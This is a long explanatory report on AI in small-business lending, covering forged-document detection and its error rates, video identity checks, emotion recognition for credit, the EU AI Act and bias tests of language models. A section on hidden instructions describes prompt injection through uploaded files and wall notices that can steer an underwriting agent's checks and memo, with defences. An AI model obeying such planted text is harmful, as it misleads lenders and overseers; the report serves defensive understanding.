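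Some evidence suggests that the threat is smaller than it sounds. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that image generators could imitate the look of an identity document but not the structure that forensic examiners check. This finding may not apply to payslips, which have far fewer security features to imitate. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, quotes a practitioner who has yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him, although he would be unlikely to know if one had.

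### Traces in the file

A PDF contains information that the page does not display, such as the program that created it, the date it was last modified and the number of times changes were saved. A checker should question a bank statement created in a graphics program. But a detail that is unusual for one issuer may be normal for another, so the checker needs to know what each issuer's files usually contain.

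El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues (2026), in *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints*, built a system that learns this from genuine samples. It groups its checks into modules, for instance one for metadata and one for fonts. Each module i receives a score sᵢ from 0 to 100, set by the most serious anomaly it finds, and has a weight wᵢ. The score for the file is

S = max(Σwᵢsᵢ ÷ Σwᵢ, 0.9 × the highest sᵢ)

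A score above 49 counts as suspicious and one above 69 as a forgery. One edited file scored 85 for metadata and 65 for fonts, but its weighted average was only 37.9 because the other modules found nothing. To keep the average from hiding strong evidence found by a single module, the system also calculates 0.9 times the highest module score. That gave 76.5, so the system classified the file as a forgery.

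With genuine samples to compare against, the system flagged all 300 of the simpler forgeries and none of the 60 genuine files, but it missed all 60 forgeries made to match the issuer's usual profile. Without samples, it flagged every file, genuine or forged. The test used synthetic medical certificates from two invented issuers. Files forged in the same way always got the same result, so the 300 simpler forgeries amount to only five techniques tried on two issuers.

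A lender could collect sample statements from the few large banks whose statements it sees every day, but it could hardly collect sample payslips from every small employer. Many honest applicants also send a photograph or scan of a paper document, and the file's metadata describe the phone or scanner.

### Traces in the image

Image forensics looks for inconsistencies in the pixels. For example, scanning leaves slight colour distortions on genuine characters, and *Scanned documents forensics* (2025) describes a method that finds inserted characters by the absence of these distortions.

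Detectors built for older kinds of editing do much worse on AI edits. Wu and colleagues measured how well each detector ranked forged images above genuine ones, with 0.5 being no better than chance. DocTamper, trained on conventional document forgeries, scored 0.98 on its developers' own test but 0.563 on the AI edits. TruFor, a general forgery detector, scored 0.96 on photographs but 0.751 on the AI edits. One of the study's researchers works for Scam.ai, which sells forgery detection.

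Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, tested six detectors on photographed documents that an AI model had regenerated. With each detector set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine documents, the best caught 59.4% of the fakes and the worst caught 5.3%, about what random flagging would achieve. The best had caught 72.7% of AI-generated pictures of ordinary scenes. Documents are mostly blank background, which offers a detector few clues, and the traces of AI generation tend to be confined to small areas.

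An issuer can make later changes easier to find by adding an invisible watermark before it releases a document. *VeriOrigin* (2026) does this, and on 100 forged pages its map of the altered area closely matched the true area, with an F1 of 0.955. F1 fell to 0.319 after JPEG compression at quality 90, and phones and upload forms often compress images. The method also cannot detect changes to documents that the issuer never watermarked.

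### Image-reading models as detectors

A lender whose agent already reads the bakery's statements might ask the same model whether they look genuine. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on that kind of question, using 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images containing a lot of text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 50.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the real images. Gemini 3 Pro caught 55.1% with 6.6% false alarms, and GPT-5.4 caught 37.8% with 2.6%. (Gemini's published overall accuracy is higher than these two rates imply, so one of its figures may be wrong.) GAPL, the best specialised detector, caught 76.2% but wrongly flagged 17.5% of the real images. About 80% of the images were screenshots from sources such as news sites and forums, so the rates may not apply to loan files. Newer models may also do better.

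Models have also tended not to call images fake in other tests. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested four models on 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes and 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. The models never rejected a real photograph, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the images from one of the strongest generators. In the same test, 136 members of the public judged 64.8% of images correctly overall, but did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators.

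Giving a model forensic tools can make it more likely to flag tampered images, but also more likely to flag real ones. In *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025), which used general images, GPT-4.1 caught 13.0% of tampered images on its own and 65.7% with tools. The share of real images it correctly passed fell from 95.9% to 70.4%.

### Why most flagged files may be genuine

Suppose 1% of a lender's files contain a forgery, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine files. Among 10,000 files, 100 contain a forgery and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine files. So only 90 of the 585 flagged files, about 15%, contain a forgery.

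With p for the share of files that are forged, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged files that are forged is

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

The table applies this to the measured rates, still assuming that 1% of files are forged.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Forged files flagged, per 10,000 files | Genuine files flagged, per 10,000 files | Share of flagged files that are forged |
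|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 1.2% | 51 | 119 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 2.6% | 38 | 257 | 13% |
| Best detector in Fu and colleagues | 59.4% | 5% | 59 | 495 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.1% | 6.6% | 55 | 653 | 8% |
| GAPL | 76.2% | 17.5% | 76 | 1,733 | 4% |

Claude's flags are the most reliable because it raises so few false alarms, but it misses about half of the forgeries. How often a flag is right also depends heavily on p, which no lender knows exactly. If 10% of files were forged, two-thirds of the flags in the first row would be right. A forgery rate that high could be realistic for applications from a broker already under suspicion.

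If 15% of flagged files are forged, refusing every flagged applicant would turn away more than five honest people for each forger. A flag is a much better reason to check again than to refuse. If a second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 forged and about 25 genuine files would fail both, so 77% of those files would be forged. A second AI model is unlikely to be that independent, because Tan and colleagues found that the four models' errors were strongly correlated with each other, though largely uncorrelated with people's.

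### Comparing documents with one another

A forger who changes one figure often has to change others to match. In many of the receipts that Wu and colleagues forged, the new total looked right on the page but did not equal the sum of the items. If the bakery's owner raises the cash flow on the tax return, the deposits on the bank statements should be too low to support it.

Ren and colleagues tested whether people notice mismatches in forged documents, such as an account number that differs between two parts of a statement. They hired three people with experience as underwriters or loan processors and gave each a set of forged files containing known errors, without saying that the files had been altered. The reviewers raised a concern that pointed to a real edit in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%).

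All 14 involved mismatched account or taxpayer numbers. The reviewers noticed 9 of the 23 files with a mismatch inside the file, but 5 of the 78 where the mismatch appeared only in comparison with another document. Their suspicions about appearance did not help, because the cropped-looking transactions and uneven backgrounds they questioned on savings statements also appeared on genuine ones.

The study used only three reviewers, too few to establish a general detection rate, and included no genuine files, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The researchers work for Scam.ai. Still, matching account numbers across a hundred pages is tedious for a person but easy for ordinary software. The software would have to allow for some mismatches, because honest applicants move house and have several accounts. It also wouldn't detect a forgery if the forger changed every document consistently.

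AI can also hide a mismatch in a document by correcting it. A cheque states its amount in figures and in words, and a bank can compare the two. Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, found that models can return matching amounts when the entries on the cheque do not match. The comparison then passes because the software compares the model's two outputs, not the two entries on the cheque. The study counted a blank entry as zero, so in some cases the model may have filled in a missing amount.

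### Data taken directly from the source

The stronger defence is to get records directly from their source instead of from the applicant. With the owner's permission, the lender can request the bakery's transactions from its bank, wages from a payroll provider or the filed return from the tax authority. The applicant never handles these copies, so they can't edit them.

Where a direct connection is not available, the issuer can attach an electronic seal, which identifies the issuer and becomes invalid if someone changes the file. In *Why Lending Needs A New Trust Model*, Slikker (2026) argues that lenders should move to sealed documents and data issued at the source. He has a commercial interest in this change because he runs Digidentity, a digital-identity company. Seals are not foolproof. El Jakani and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers changed what a signed PDF displayed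 without invalidating its signature.

Filed tax data would have exposed a draft return in the Australian cases if the owner had filed something different or nothing. They would be less useful against a shell company that files returns and pays real wages into a real account, because the bank record would be accurate and authentic even though the job did not exist. AUSTRAC found such patterns by combining data from several banks, and a single lender reviewing one application may be unable to see them. The lender also has to confirm that the data belong to the applicant, which faked faces on video calls make harder.

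### Instructions hidden in a file

An LLM receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's document as one sequence of text. If the document contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the agent may follow it, even though it came from the applicant. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The person who checks the file may never notice the sentence. *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) demonstrated a related attack, in which content planted in a document can steer a document-reading model to a chosen wrong answer.

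A false figure does more limited damage than a hidden instruction. The edited $58,500 changes the bakery's ratio and anything based on it, but an officer who obtains the filed tax return can correct it. An instruction can change which documents the agent opens, which checks it performs, what it leaves out of the memo and other parts of how it works. Every figure in the file may still be true, so reconciling the balances or obtaining the bank's records would not reveal the instruction. If several agents share the work, the first may also pass the instruction to the others in its summary.

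One protection is to treat documents strictly as data. A separate model with no access to other tools reads the upload and returns only fixed fields, such as a date or an amount, and ordinary code rejects anything else. A field that accepts only numbers cannot pass a sentence to the next agent, although the number in it may still be wrong. This suits bank statements better than the accountant's letter about the roadworks, where the useful information is in the free text. The bank can also tell the model to ignore instructions in documents, but this is only more text in the model's input and does not guarantee that the model will ignore them.

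The bank should therefore also limit what the agent can do if it is misled. An agent that reads uploads doesn't need to change policy rules, send money or open other customers' files. If it lacks those permissions, a planted instruction can still make it write a misleading memo, but cannot make it release the loan.

Requiring approval before any such action gives a person the chance to stop it. Software outside the agent has to enforce this requirement, because it offers no protection if the agent can mark its own work as approved. The officer also needs to see the original documents and the rules engine's result, since the planted text may have shaped the memo.

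## Judging borrowers and businesses from video

A lender can also meet the bakery's owner on a video call, which may help it confirm who the owner is or look at the premises without sending anyone. More controversially, some lenders try to judge from a borrower's face and voice whether they will repay.

Each use of video needs its own evidence. An identity check works if it accepts the right person and rejects impostors, which a lender can test directly. An inspection works if it correctly establishes whether the equipment on screen, such as a bakery's ovens, is at the business and belongs to it. A judgment about repayment has to predict what borrowers do months later and add information that the lender's records don't already provide. Software that matches faces to passports almost perfectly may still be useless for predicting repayment.

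### Identity checks and faked video

Face-matching software compares the person on camera with the photograph on an identity document. Since a fraudster can get someone else's photograph, lenders add a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. In an active check, the person has to do something, such as turn their head or read out a number. A passive check analyses the picture for signs of a flat surface, a screen or a mask.

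Attackers get around these checks in two main ways. In a presentation attack, they hold something up to the camera, such as a photograph or a phone playing a recording. In an injection attack, they feed video straight into the application in place of the camera's signal. Injected video shows no paper edge or screen glare, so a passive check built to find those may pass it. A recording cannot follow an unexpected instruction to turn the head, but an attacker using face-swapping software can, because the software puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head. The lender therefore also needs to check that the video comes from a physical camera.

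India has detailed rules for identifying customers by video. Its central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has allowed banks and other lenders to do this since 2020 and treats it as equal to a meeting in person. The lender's own trained employee must run the call live and record the customer's consent. The employee must vary the questions so that prerecorded answers won't work, and must end the application if someone appears to be prompting the customer. Software checks that the customer is a live person and matches the face, and the recording of the call includes the customer's location and the time. The lender also verifies the customer's tax number with the issuing authority. The account becomes usable only after a second check, called a concurrent audit. The lender remains responsible for the identification, whatever the software reports.

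These layers catch different frauds. Checking identity details with the issuer can expose a fraudster whose face swap is perfect, while checking the face can expose one who has stolen genuine details. None of the layers can establish that the person on the call will control the money. A real customer may be borrowing for someone else, under pressure or for a fee, and the rule on prompting catches this only if the other person is careless.

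Liveness checks can also reject honest people. Some ask the customer to blink, which some acid attack survivors cannot do. A group of survivors challenged this in India's Supreme Court, which held in *Pragya Prasun v Union of India* (2025) that digital identity checks must be accessible to people with disabilities. An alternative to blinking is easy to provide, because the check only has to establish that a live person is present.

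### Remote inspection

Suppose the bank wants to see the bakery's existing ovens before it accepts them as collateral. A live video call provides useful evidence and is far cheaper than a visit. The owner can show that there are two ovens, read out their serial numbers and switch the ovens on. The officer can also see whether the shop is open and roughly how busy it is.

The camera doesn't show who owns the ovens. The borrower may lease them, or another lender may already have a claim on them. The bank has to check purchase invoices and the public register of secured loans, where the serial numbers help. The video is also weak evidence of the ovens' value, since an oven that heats up for five minutes may fail after an hour.

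An owner who wants to mislead the bank has several options:

- Staging: the owner borrows equipment for the day, or stacks empty boxes behind a row of full ones. Software that counts 200 boxes has no way to count what is inside them.
- Framing: the owner keeps the leaking roof or the idle second oven out of the picture.
- Reused footage: the owner sends a recording from a better year, or from another shop.

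A live call makes reused footage harder to pass off, especially if the officer directs the camera. The officer can ask the owner to start in the street, walk to the ovens without interrupting the video and open a box from the back row. Location data help a little, but software can fake them. Staging is harder to detect because everything on the screen is real.

Visits in person have the same weakness. In the salad oil scandal of 1963, lenders had advanced money against tanks of vegetable oil in New Jersey that held mostly water, with a layer of oil on top. Inspectors had gone to the tanks and taken samples. Video has one advantage here, which is that a bank can afford to inspect more often and at shorter notice, leaving less time for staging. It loses smell, touch and a view of whatever the owner doesn't film. (A multimodal agent that watches the video can also read text in the picture, so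 a notice on the bakery's wall could carry the kind of hidden instruction that an uploaded document can.)

### Expressions as predictors of repayment

Ping An, a Chinese financial group, was an early user of facial analysis in lending. TechNode's *Chinese banks start scanning borrowers’ facial movements* (2018) reports that the company was testing software to detect possible fraud from borrowers' micro-expressions, facial movements that last a fraction of a second. Academics already disputed whether such systems were reliable. Ping An claimed on its social-media account that the software helped loan officers judge applicants more accurately, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Fuller Treacy Money's *What Your Face May Tell Lenders About Whether You're Creditworthy*.

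*A good sketch is better than a long speech* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, Review of Finance, 2025) provides the most direct academic evidence. The study used machine learning to measure micro-expressions of happiness and fear in videos of borrowers applying for consumer loans, then compared these with later repayment. Borrowers who showed more happiness were less likely to fall behind, and those who showed more fear were more likely to.

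The data came from one leading microfinance company, and both results survived various robustness tests, according to Zhongnan University of Economics and Law's *Professor Jing Shi, Chief Expert at the base, published a collaborative paper* (2025), an announcement by one researcher's university. It also explains that the team chose micro-expressions because people show them involuntarily, so they should reveal a borrower's true intentions better than ordinary expressions do. An earlier abstract, in Renmin University of China's *Seminar (Dept. of Finance)* (2022), describes the same two results but refers only to "facial expressions". The later wording may just be more precise, but the difference matters because borrowers can control an ordinary smile, so the team's reason for using micro-expressions doesn't apply to it.

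Chang and colleagues propose an economic explanation. Happiness may reflect an expectation of adequate income, and fear may reflect uncertainty about it. Both would affect whether the borrower can pay.

An association like this can be real and still be a poor basis for decisions, because false alarms swamp it just as they do with forgery detectors. Suppose 5% of a lender's borrowers fall behind, and software detects fear in 30% of them and in 20% of everyone else. Then 7.3% of the borrowers with a fearful expression fall behind, compared with 4.4% of the others. With enough loans, that gap would be statistically significant, but a lender that refused everyone who looked afraid would turn away more than twelve reliable borrowers for each unreliable one. (These numbers are invented to illustrate the point and do not come from the study.)

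A lender would also want to know how much information the expressions add to the credit score, income and existing debts. If borrowers look worried because they already have large debts, the credit report contains the same information in a form they can check.

Lendsqr, a Nigerian company that makes lending software, is developing a model that analyses voice and video for people such as kiosk traders who have no payslips or bank statements. Balogun, writing in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, reports that the model looks for signals such as tone, confidence and coherence, and that the chief executive says it is not a lie detector. These applicants might otherwise get no loan, so even a weak predictor could help some of them. The company claims accuracy of up to 76%, but that figure means little without the share of borrowers who repay, because if 80% do, a lender that approves everyone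 is right 80% of the time.

### From a face to a default

The explanation that Chang and colleagues offer is a chain. The expression reveals an emotion, the emotion reflects the borrower's income prospects, and those prospects affect repayment. Each link loses some information. If the correlation at every link were 0.5, and nothing else connected the two ends, the correlation between expression and repayment would be

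0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Expression would then account for less than 2% of the variation in repayment.

#### From expression to emotion

Psychologists have studied the first link for decades. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether particular facial movements reveal particular emotions. An observer can infer fear from an expression only if people usually make it when they are afraid (reliability) and seldom make it otherwise (specificity), and if both hold across situations and cultures.

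The review found that facial movements indicate emotion at rates above chance, but not well enough to meet those standards. People scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, for example, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. It also found that expressions vary widely across cultures, across situations and even within one person. Many studies that appeared to show universal expressions had asked people to match posed faces to a short list of emotion words, which makes agreement easier.

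This criticism also applies to micro-expressions. People can't easily fake them, but an involuntary movement can still have several causes. Micro-expressions are also harder to record. A webcam that takes 30 pictures a second captures an expression lasting a fifth of a second in six of them. On a poor connection at 10 pictures a second, it captures the expression in only two, and video compression may smooth out the movement in those. Bad lighting has a similar effect. The software therefore gets the least usable detail from borrowers with the cheapest phones and weakest signals.

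Disability can change a person's expression without changing their emotion. Parkinson's disease often makes the face rigid, a stroke can paralyse one side of it, and some autistic people show emotion in ways that others misread. Rigidity is a particular worry because researchers have proposed it as a warning sign. *A Video-Based Screening System for Automated Risk Assessment using Nuanced Facial Features* found signs of rigidity in mock crime interviews and built a screening system around it, partly because the usual facial signs of emotion might not work well in automated interviews. A lender that used rigidity as a sign of risk could penalise applicants for an illness.

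General AI models may add further errors by describing a video incorrectly. *E-AVI* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict human ratings of candidates in job interview videos. On one set of videos, GPT-4o without special training tended to rank people in the opposite order from the human raters, with a rank correlation of −0.42. On a small set of interviews with hotel employees, its correlation was 0.33. The researchers' own trained system did better, at 0.54 and 0.64, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

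That system also lists the observations behind its scores, each with a timestamp. Two people checked 275 of its visual observations and found 77.4% fully supported by the recording, 12.7% partly supported or overstated, and 9.8% unsupported. At that rate, a credit memo listing ten such observations would include about one unsupported observation on average. Removing the candidates' words hurt the system's rankings more than removing the picture did. All of these results measure agreement with human raters, who may be wrong about the person.

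#### From emotion to income

Even if the software detected fear perfectly, a lender would still need to know what the borrower was afraid of. The bakery's owner might expect sales to fall, but might also dislike cameras, struggle with English or badly need the loan. If the lender reveals a high interest rate before the recording ends, the rate may worry the borrower and also make the payments harder to meet. A cheerful applicant may have a secure income or be too optimistic about a weak business.

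A lender could reply that it doesn't need the chain if expressions predict default in its own data, whatever the reason. This is the best argument for using expressions, and some evidence supports it. In *What's in a Face?*, an experiment with records of real cash loans, a machine-learning algorithm could predict repayment from borrowers' facial information.

But without knowing why the pattern holds, the lender can't know when it will stop. *Business Applications of Visual Inference*, an online textbook chapter, warns that face-based credit signals can reflect grooming, income or whether the picture came from a professional photographer or a webcam. A new phone app with a different camera could then change people's scores even if their finances stayed the same. The lender would have to retest the model on later borrowers, on other groups of applicants and with other equipment, each time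 comparing it with a model that uses only the ordinary records.

#### Applicants who learn to perform

Once a score affects who gets a loan, applicants and brokers have a reason to learn what raises it. Facial expression already seems to affect who gets funded online. The Association for Psychological Science's *Microlending Success Starts with a Smile* describes a study of 13,500 appeals on Kiva, a website where the public funds small loans. The study suggests that positive cues such as a smiling photograph help an appeal succeed. Davis, Warnick and colleagues argue in *Gender and Counterstereotypical Facial Expressions of Emotion in Crowdfunded Microlending* that an expression that runs against a gender stereotype can help too, so the most useful expression may differ for men and women. Both studies concern who gets funded, and an expression that attracts funding does not necessarily predict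 repayment.

Something similar may be happening to written applications. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI age*, a 2026 presentation based on old loan requests from the US website Prosper, finds that LLMs could have improved applicants' writing and therefore their chances of getting a loan. If lenders could once learn something about applicants from careful writing, they can learn less when anyone can get it from a chatbot. Software that can swap a face on a live video call can presumably also change micro-expressions that the borrower may not be able to control. A model trained on borrowers who didn't know it was scoring their expressions may not work on borrowers who do.

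### Officers' written impressions

Long before video software, lenders judged borrowers' character, usually by sending someone to visit. *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the notes from such visits predict default. The data covered 4,172 short-term loans from a Chinese bank to small farm businesses, with an average of 107 words of notes per loan. Only 64 of the borrowers defaulted.

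The table gives the results for the type of model that did best overall. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary credit data | 0.609 |
| Local weather over the previous year | 0.636 |
| Officer's notes | 0.661 |
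| Credit data and notes | 0.681 |
| Credit data and weather | 0.697 |
| All three | 0.747 |

The notes did slightly better than the credit data, and the two together did better than either alone. Adding weather to the credit data helped at least as much as adding the officers' impressions, which is plausible for farms.

The differences are less certain than they look because the test set, 30% of the loans, had only about 19 defaults. With so few, a standard approximation puts the margin of error for an AUC at about ±0.13, far more than the gap between notes and credit data. The paper reports much narrower intervals, of about 0.002, but these describe the average over 5,000 resamples and shrink as the number of resamples grows. The team also repeated the test with different random seeds, which helps somewhat, but the whole dataset has only 64 defaults.

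It is also unclear which part of a note is useful. One officer wrote that the borrower was honest, got on well with the neighbours and had repaid three earlier loans on time. Another mentioned a stable cash flow and several sows about to give birth. A third included the borrower's credit rating. The model may be learning from the officer's judgment of character or from ordinary financial facts in the note. A bank could find out by testing the two kinds of sentence separately.

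Officers' impressions have known weaknesses as well. *Making Sense of Soft Information* found that loans approved on busy days, before weekends or around holidays turned out worse when officers had relied more on information that is hard to put into numbers. The researchers attribute this to inattention. In *What's in a Face?*, Peking University students decided on past loan applications, with or without facial information about the borrower. Seeing the faces did not improve their decisions, because the students misjudged them and relied on them too much. An officer may well misjudge a fear score on the screen and rely on it too much.

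A visit note still has an advantage over a fear score because much of it can be checked. Someone can count the sows, and the bank's records show whether the borrower repaid earlier loans. The bakery's officer could likewise write that the shop had a queue at 8 a.m. and that one oven was out of use, without describing the owner's manner.

### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The legislators justify the rules by citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which closely match the tests that Barrett and colleagues applied.

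The ban does not cover lending. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' emotions, but tracking its customers' emotions does not break this ban. Similarly, if a bank used software to score both faces on a video call with a loan applicant, it would break the ban by scoring the employee's face but not by scoring the applicant's.

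In lending, emotion recognition is instead "high-risk", a category that requires measures such as documentation, testing and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists by name, including emotion recognition. A separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them took effect on 2 August 2026.

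Software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be is not on the Act's high-risk list. The list's entry on credit covers assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A lender that followed Ping An and looked for fraud in micro-expressions might therefore avoid that entry, but the entry on emotion recognition would still cover it. If the bakery is a company, a loan to it would also fall outside the entry on credit, but reading the owner's emotions from video would still fall under the entry on emotion recognition.

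A harder case is software that detects a smile and feeds it into a default model without labelling it as happiness. Under the Act's explanatory text, merely detecting an obvious expression is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The lender could argue that the system infers none, but the definition also includes intentions, and a score for willingness to repay looks very much like an inference about intentions.

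### "Fearful expression" as a reason for refusal

Suppose a US bank refuses the bakery mainly because its software detected fear. The bank has to give specific reasons if the owner asks, and the official commentary on the rule requires these to be the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to credit, as with the age of the applicant's car. So if the fear score was a principal reason, the bank would have to disclose it, and it would be false to write "insufficient cash flow" instead.

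"Fearful expression" would therefore be an honest but poor reason to give a business owner. An owner who reads that cash flow is too low can check the calculation, correct a mistake or apply for a smaller loan, but one who reads that they looked afraid can do little except deny it. Even a copy of the recording would show only whether the owner's face moved, not whether the movement was fear or whether the fear had anything to do with the loan. The notice would also give the owner reason to ask whether the software had reacted to a disability or an unfamiliar accent, and the bank might have no good answer.

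The bank could instead use the call to decide what to ask. If the owner seems uneasy, an officer can ask why and might learn that the bakery's lease ends in six months. The bank can verify the lease and cite it in a notice, and the owner can renegotiate it. But if officers question only applicants who seem nervous to them or to software that prompts them, some groups will face more questions than others with the same finances.

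## Unequal treatment of applicants

An underwriting agent can treat applicants with the same finances differently even if it never sees them on video, because the names, schools and addresses in a loan file give clues to who they are.

### Treatment, outcomes and errors

People use the word "bias" for several problems that need different tests. Suppose the bank grants the bakery an exception at a debt service coverage ratio of 1.20, but refuses one to another bakery whose file differs only in the owner's surname. This is unequal treatment, which US lawyers call disparate treatment when the lender decides on the basis of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

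A lender can apply the same neutral rule to everyone and still produce unequal outcomes. For example, requiring at least five years in business may exclude a larger share of recent immigrants than of other business owners. The legal term for this is disparate impact. Where the law recognises it, a lender can defend the rule by showing a legitimate business need for it.

A system may make more errors for one group of applicants than for another, for example by refusing a larger share of those who would have repaid. This can happen even when the system ignores group membership and approves both groups at the same rate.

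Suppose three lenders each receive 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B.

| Lender | Same decision for matched applicants? | Approved in A | Approved in B | Reliable applicants refused in A | Reliable applicants refused in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | Yes | 68 | 44 | 20% | 20% |
| Separate cut-offs | No | 68 | 68 | 20% | 0–20% |
| One cut-off, poor records for B | Yes | 50 | 50 | 10% | 40% |

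At the lender with one cut-off, 80 applicants in A would repay, but only 40 in B. The system approves 80% of reliable applicants and 20% of unreliable ones in both groups. It passes a test of matched applications and a test of error rates, but approves far fewer people in B. If r is the share of a group that would repay, t the approval rate among reliable applicants and f the approval rate among unreliable ones, the group's approval rate is

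rt + (1 − r)f

If t and f are the same for both groups, their approval rates differ by (r_A − r_B)(t − f), which here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. This gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or the system can't tell applicants who will repay from those who won't.

The lender with separate cut-offs has the same applicants and closes the gap by accepting weaker files from B, so matched applicants from the two groups get different decisions. Of the 68 people it approves in each group, at least 28 in B will default, compared with 4 in A.

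At the last lender, 50 applicants in each group would repay. Those in B earn mostly cash, so it is hard to tell from their bank statements whether they will repay. Approval rates are equal and changing an applicant's name does not change the decision, yet the lender refuses four times as many applicants who would repay in B as in the other group. A real lender would struggle to notice this, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

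### Interest rates for matched applicants

Most experiments on LLMs test for unequal treatment, because a researcher can copy an application and change one detail. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan used this method in a well-known 2004 study, answering job advertisements with invented résumés under names that employers would associate with Black or white applicants.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models from the summer of 2024 to set mortgage rates for 197 simulated applicants whose finances resembled those in real US applications from 2019. In the simpler test, the models received only the applicant's credit score and race. In the fuller one, they also received income, loan amount, debts relative to income, and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Cook and Kazinnik then replaced the stated race with a university, either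 Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where very few students are Black.

The table gives the average gap in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). A positive number means the model charged the applicant labelled Black, or the Howard graduate, more.

| Model | Race stated, credit score only | Race stated, full profile | Profiles with any gap, full profile | University stated, full profile |
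|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 22% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 17% | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 23% | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 35% | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 42% | 12 |

With the full profile, all five models charged Black applicants higher rates. Llama 70B's gap of 32 basis points would cost about $900 a year on the average loan of $285,000. Cook and Kazinnik compare their results with a 2022 study of actual mortgages, which found a gap of 6.5 basis points after adjusting for similar information. Four of the five models had a larger gap than that.

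The results vary more than that comparison suggests. Command R favoured Black applicants by almost one percentage point when given only their credit score, but disfavoured them when given more information. At low credit scores, Mistral gave Black applicants higher interest rates but approved them with more confidence, so a bank that tested only approvals would have concluded that the model favoured them.

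Howard and Brigham Young differ in more than the race of their students. Brigham Young belongs to the Mormon church, and the two universities are in different regions, so a model may have reacted to religion or location. No lender gives a model a line of text stating the applicant's race, and Cook and Kazinnik present their test as a worst case rather than a description of what banks do.

They also tried to remove the gap by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguished "Black" from "white" in otherwise identical sentences, then adding or subtracting some of it while the model worked. This cut the average gap by about a third, and Llama 70B's gap with the full profile from 32.4 to 9.5 basis points. These reductions may be overstated, because they use whichever adjustment strength worked best on the same applicants. The method also adjusts the model for applicants of only one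 race, so a lender would have to know each applicant's race and process the file accordingly, which is itself a difference in treatment.

### Random variation that looks like bias

Cook and Kazinnik ran their models in a mode that always gives the same answer to the same input. Many systems in use can give different answers to the same input, and *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this random variation can look like discrimination.

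Suppose a model's score for one application varies between runs. The difference between two runs will average 1.13 standard deviations of that variation. The difference between the highest and lowest of six runs will average 2.53, simply because six draws have more chance of including an extreme one. A researcher who tries six names and compares their spread with the difference between two runs of one name will get a ratio of

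2.53 ÷ 1.13 ≈ 2.25

even if names have no effect. An earlier draft by the same team had found a ratio of about 2.4 and treated it as substantial disparity.

The corrected test used names that suggest Black, white or Hispanic men and women. In the lending part, the team gave 12 invented loan applications to two models, Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, which approved or refused each one and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. No lending result remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for the number of tests. In one lending condition, Llama's rate tiers varied across names more than repeated runs would explain, but no group consistently got worse rates.

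With 12 applications, the test could easily miss a small effect. When the team doubled the profiles in its hiring test from 12 to 24, four more results became significant. In all four, profiles with names suggesting white men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The direction of bias in one model or task is therefore a poor guide to its direction in another.

### Equal decisions from unequal internals

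A much larger lending test found almost no difference in decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with names common among white Americans and 27.13% of those with names common among Black Americans. The decision differed in 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two groups about equally. The paper is a preliminary draft by Bank of England researchers and represents their own views.

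The researchers then looked inside Gemma, which processes text in 48 steps called layers. Each layer represents the application as a long list of numbers. For every layer, they calculated μ, the average difference between the lists for the Black-name and white-name versions. The size of μ grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. So the model kept information related to the names through almost all of its processing, even though its decisions barely differed.

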